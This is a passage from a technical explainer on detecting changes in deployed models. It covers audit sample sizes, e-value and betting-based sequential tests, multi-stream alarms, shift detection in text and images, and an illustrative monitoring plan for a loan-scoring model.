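where p₀ = 0.05, p₁ = 0.10 and z_β = 0.84 for 80% power. A standard normal variable exceeds z_α with probability α. For a single one-sided test at the 5% level, z_α is 1.645 and n is about 150. Dividing the 5% over 52 weekly tests raises z_α to 3.10 and n to about 345. If each review takes ten minutes, the weekly work rises from 25 hours to about 58.

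These figures are slightly optimistic because errors come in whole numbers. With 150 cases, the alarm threshold must be 13 errors to keep the audit's false-alarm rate below 5%, which gives the audit a power of about 75%.

The cases must also be a random sample. If officers reviewed only disputed decisions, their error rate would be a poor guide to the rate among the rest. Even a random audit has little power to detect a change in a small group. If errors double only among the 10% of applicants who are self-employed, the overall rate rises from 5% to 5.5%, and a single test at the 5% significance level would need about 12,000 cases to detect the rise. A separate audit of 150 self-employed applicants would be as likely to detect the change.

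### Evidence that accumulates from week to week

A betting test keeps the evidence from earlier weeks, which a weekly test discards. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define an e-value as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. An e-process is a series that gives an e-value whenever the operator stops, such as the gambler's capital in a conformal test. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) emphasizes that the operator may stop or continue for any reason without invalidating later conclusions.

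For the audit, the capital starts at 1. Each case multiplies it by the probability of that case's outcome at a 10% error rate, divided by the probability at a 5% error rate. An error multiplies the capital by 0.10/0.05 = 2, and a correct decision multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. If the error rate stays at 5%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, and by Ville's inequality, an alarm set to go off at a capital of 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever doing so.

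If the error rate is 10% from the start, the logarithm of the capital grows by about 0.0207 per case, so the capital takes roughly 145 cases to reach 20, or about three weeks at 50 reviews a week. The capital tends to grow only when the error rate is above 7.2%, so the test will usually miss a rise to a lower rate.

As with the conformal test, earlier losses delay the detection of a late change. After half a year at 5%, a doubled error rate would typically take about 24 weeks to bring the capital up to 20. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure avoids this by starting a new gambler with one unit of capital at every case and adding up what they all hold. If L_t is the multiplier for case t, the total is

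M_t = (M_{t−1} + 1) L_t.

While nothing has changed, the expected total is at most the number of units put in. A process with this property is called an e-detector. Raising an alarm when M reaches b guarantees an average of at least b cases before a false alarm, which is the same kind of guarantee CUSUM gives. With 50 reviews a week, b = 52,000 means an average of at least 20 years before a false alarm. If the error rate doubles, a gambler who starts at that moment would reach the threshold in about 11 weeks, no matter when the doubling happens. The weekly test with 345 cases has an 80% chance of detecting the doubling in the first week, but it needs almost seven times as many reviews per week.

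Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that an operator cannot have a finite average time to a false alarm and also limit the chance of ever having one. If the average is finite, a false alarm is certain to come eventually, and when nothing has changed, everything reported at the first alarm is false. The operator must either accept an occasional false alarm or limit that chance and detect late changes more slowly.

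They also measured how much monitoring many streams at once, such as a lender's error rates in 100 regions, delays detection. Each simulated stream was normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean of some streams rose by 0.5 after 100 observations. The table shows the delay until a method had 80% of the changed streams flagged at the same time.

| Threshold for each stream | Chance of any false alarm in 400 observations | Delay, 10 streams changed | Delay, 50 streams changed |
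|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000, no correction for the number of streams | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| 800,000, Bonferroni | 3.1% | 104 | 112 |
| 800,000/r, where r streams exceed it | 3.1% | 85 | 77 |

Bonferroni multiplies the threshold by 100 but less than doubles the delay, because evidence grows exponentially after a change. Each new observation adds 0.125 on average to the logarithm of the evidence, so the factor of 100 should lengthen the delay by about ln(100)/0.125 = 37 observations, close to the 43 in the simulation with 10 changed streams. The last rule lowers the threshold when several streams show evidence of a change at the same time. It limits the expected share of reports that are false, which is a weaker requirement than limiting the expected number of false reports.

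E-values from different monitors can also be averaged, and the result is still an e-value no matter how the monitors depend on each other. With five monitors, the average reaches 20 if one of them reaches 100 alone or if all five reach 20, whereas Bonferroni requires one monitor to reach 100 even when all five agree. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) warns that averaging e-processes built on different information can break the guarantee. For example, a conformal gambler's bets are fair to someone who sees only the ranks of the scores, but an operator who also sees the raw records might use them to stop when the capital happens to be high. Shrinking the e-process before averaging restores the guarantee but loses a logarithmic amount of evidence.

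Some sequential tests raise an alarm only when a change is harmful. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) tests for a rise in the model's error, using immediate or delayed labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) and *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) use the average error since monitoring began, so a late change has less effect on the result. After 40 weeks at 5% error and 10 weeks at 10%, the average is only 6%. The 2024 method raises alarms based on the inputs alone, so it cannot detect a change confined to P(Y|X).

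### Betting on changes in text and images

Text and images have no natural columns to compare, and an operator who fixes a distance in advance may choose one that hardly responds to the change that occurs. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use a classifier that keeps learning what to look for:

1. The operator sets aside 30 normal records as a calibration set.
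2. The monitor turns each record into numbers, either with an embedding or by having an LLM answer yes-or-no questions about it.
3. Before each new record arrives, the monitor estimates when a change is most likely to have happened and trains a classifier to tell earlier records from later ones.
4. The classifier gives the new record a score from 0 to 1. The return, r_t, is this score minus the average score of the calibration set.
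5. The capital becomes M_t = (1 + M_{t−1})(1 + 0.5r_t), and the alarm sounds when it reaches b.

If the capital is 9, the new record scores 0.8 and the calibration records average 0.4, the capital becomes 10 × 1.2 = 12. If nothing has changed, the new record and the calibration records come from the same distribution, so the expected return is close to zero regardless of how the monitor chose its classifier. This holds only if the classifier was trained without the new record and the calibration set.

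With a finite calibration set, the guarantee on false alarms is approximate. In simulations with 10 to 1,000 calibration records, the average time to a false alarm fell short of its target mainly when the set had 10 records and the target was 10,000. Some alarms came earlier with smaller sets, which an average can hide. With 30 records and a threshold of 300, the alarm times resembled those of a monitor given the exact normal distribution.

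Zhou and colleagues compared these monitors with conformal monitors whose scores stayed fixed. The "combined" monitor in the table averages the e-detectors based on embeddings and on LLM questions.

| Data | Change | Fastest monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Share that mention ambience rises from 52% to 88% | LLM questions, then combined |
| Bird photographs | Share with yellow bills rises from 17% to 64% | Combined, then LLM questions |
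| Bird photographs | Share with white crowns rises from 30% to 95% | Combined, then LLM questions |
| Clinicians' edits to notes drafted by an AI scribe | Vendor updates the scribe | Combined and embeddings |

On the reviews, the monitor using LLM questions detected the change only slightly later than a fixed monitor that used the true difference between the two sets of embeddings. A fixed monitor that used a written description of the true change was slow, apparently because the description's embedding pointed in the wrong direction. The scribe update at the University of California, San Francisco, changed the whole structure of the notes, which favoured embeddings, but the questions still helped staff interpret the alarm. Questions about unneeded content, which often asked whether the clinician had removed some, applied to 79% of notes before the update and 60% after.

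The ranking of monitors by detection delay is more informative than the delays themselves. When a monitor raised no alarm, the experiments counted the end of the stream as the detection time, which understates the delay of slow monitors. The changes also came early. The review and bird streams changed after only 50 records, and the monitor placed no bets on the first 30 of them. The experiments therefore do not test how a monitor performs after running for months.

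Zhou and colleagues checked for false alarms on unchanged streams of reviews and photographs, and the average times to a false alarm were consistent with the targets or longer. They did not run this check on the scribe data or on the monitors that used LLM questions. For the LLM-question monitors, they argue that choosing questions from past records keeps the bets fair. This holds only if the LLM answers consistently, so an unannounced change to that model could set off a false alarm about the monitored system. Monitoring one stream with LLM questions cost a median of $1.64 to $13.59, depending on the data.

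None of the experiments changed the input-output relationship while holding the inputs fixed. An operator could combine each input with its output in one record, but a change in the inputs alone might then trigger an alarm. Zhou and colleagues also used a logistic regression classifier, which can miss changes like the sign-product reversal.

### Conversations whose records depend on each other

Zhou and colleagues prove their guarantee by assuming that records are independent. Xie argues that this assumption is wrong for a deployed language model. Each interaction consists of a prompt, a response and any feedback from the user or a tool, and the next prompt may depend on everything before it. Users adapt to earlier answers, so the order of the records matters and exchangeability is hard to justify.

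A single misunderstanding can cause four errors in a chatbot's log if the user rephrases the question three times and gets a wrong answer each time. Suppose an audit samples five messages from each of 30 conversations. If errors within a conversation have a correlation of 0.5, the 150 messages provide only as much evidence as 150/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 50 independent messages. Sampling one message from each of 150 conversations would largely avoid this loss.

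Betting does not remove the problem, because each bet must be fair given everything that has already happened. Suppose that even in normal times, 30% of errors are followed by another error. After an error, the audit's average multiplier is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.947 = 1.26, so the capital can grow even though nothing has changed.

Xie proposes scoring each completed interaction, for example on reliability or safety, and testing whether the score's distribution given the past has changed. This requires a good model of how the scores normally depend on the past. Xie's paper is a position paper with no experiments, so it is unclear how well operators could build such a model for a real chatbot. Xie also recommends linking alarms to actions, such as recalibration, human review or suspending a feature. After a real change, the operator may have to rebuild any earlier guarantees from new data.

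### An illustrative plan for the loan model

The following plan is an illustration, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It assumes that the loan model always gives the same application the same score, and that the audit works as described above.

| Part | Change it can catch | How soon | What it misses | Action its alarm supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly distance test on applications | New kinds or proportions of applicants | Usually weeks | Changes confined to default rates or to the model | Find which inputs moved and check the model on those applicants |
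| Weekly joint test of applications and scores | Changed scoring of live applicants, as well as changed inputs | Usually weeks | Changed default rates, and small changes among many inputs | Rescore recent applications with a saved copy of the model |
| Daily probes | Changes in the model or its software | Next day | Changes that affect none of the probes, and changed default rates | Pause or reverse the latest release |
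| Weekly labelled audit | More wrong decisions, including those caused by misread documents | About 1 week with 345 cases, or 11 weeks with 50 and betting | Changed default rates, and errors in small groups | Correct the affected decisions and trace the cause |
| Residual test when repayments arrive | Default rates that no longer match the scores | At least 12 months after lending | Changes affecting more recent loans, and errors that cancel within a group | Change prices and reserves, then decide whether to retrain |

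The probes need no statistical threshold, because any difference in score is real. If each of the other four parts has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of any false alarm is at most 20%. A chatbot's answers vary, so its daily probes would also need a share of the allowed false-alarm rate. Dividing a 5% yearly chance across 365 daily tests gives a threshold of 0.00014 per test, and a permutation test needs at least 7,300 shuffles to produce a p-value that small.

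The combination of alarms helps identify the cause. When the comparison website sends more indebted applicants, the distance test should sound and the joint test may follow, while the probes' scores stay the same. The lender would then check whether the model is accurate for the new applicants before paying to retrain it. When a release drops the debt field, the probes detect the change the next morning, but the distance test does not sound. If only the joint test sounds, a release may have changed scores for a group that the probes do not include. The lender could identify the group by rescoring recent applications with the saved model.

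The residual test should be run separately on applicants with high and low debts, so that opposite errors in the two groups do not cancel. With 200 loans to applicants with high debts, a rise in the default rate from 12% to 22% would move the average residual by more than four standard errors.

A planned release will also set off the probes, and often the joint test. The lender should send the probes to the old and new versions before the switch, check that the differences are intended, and then start a new reference. Otherwise the expected alarm could hide an accidental change in the same release.

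When rising interest rates change who defaults but not who applies, the first four parts should not raise an alarm. The lender then has to wait for the residual test, unless early missed payments provide a warning first.
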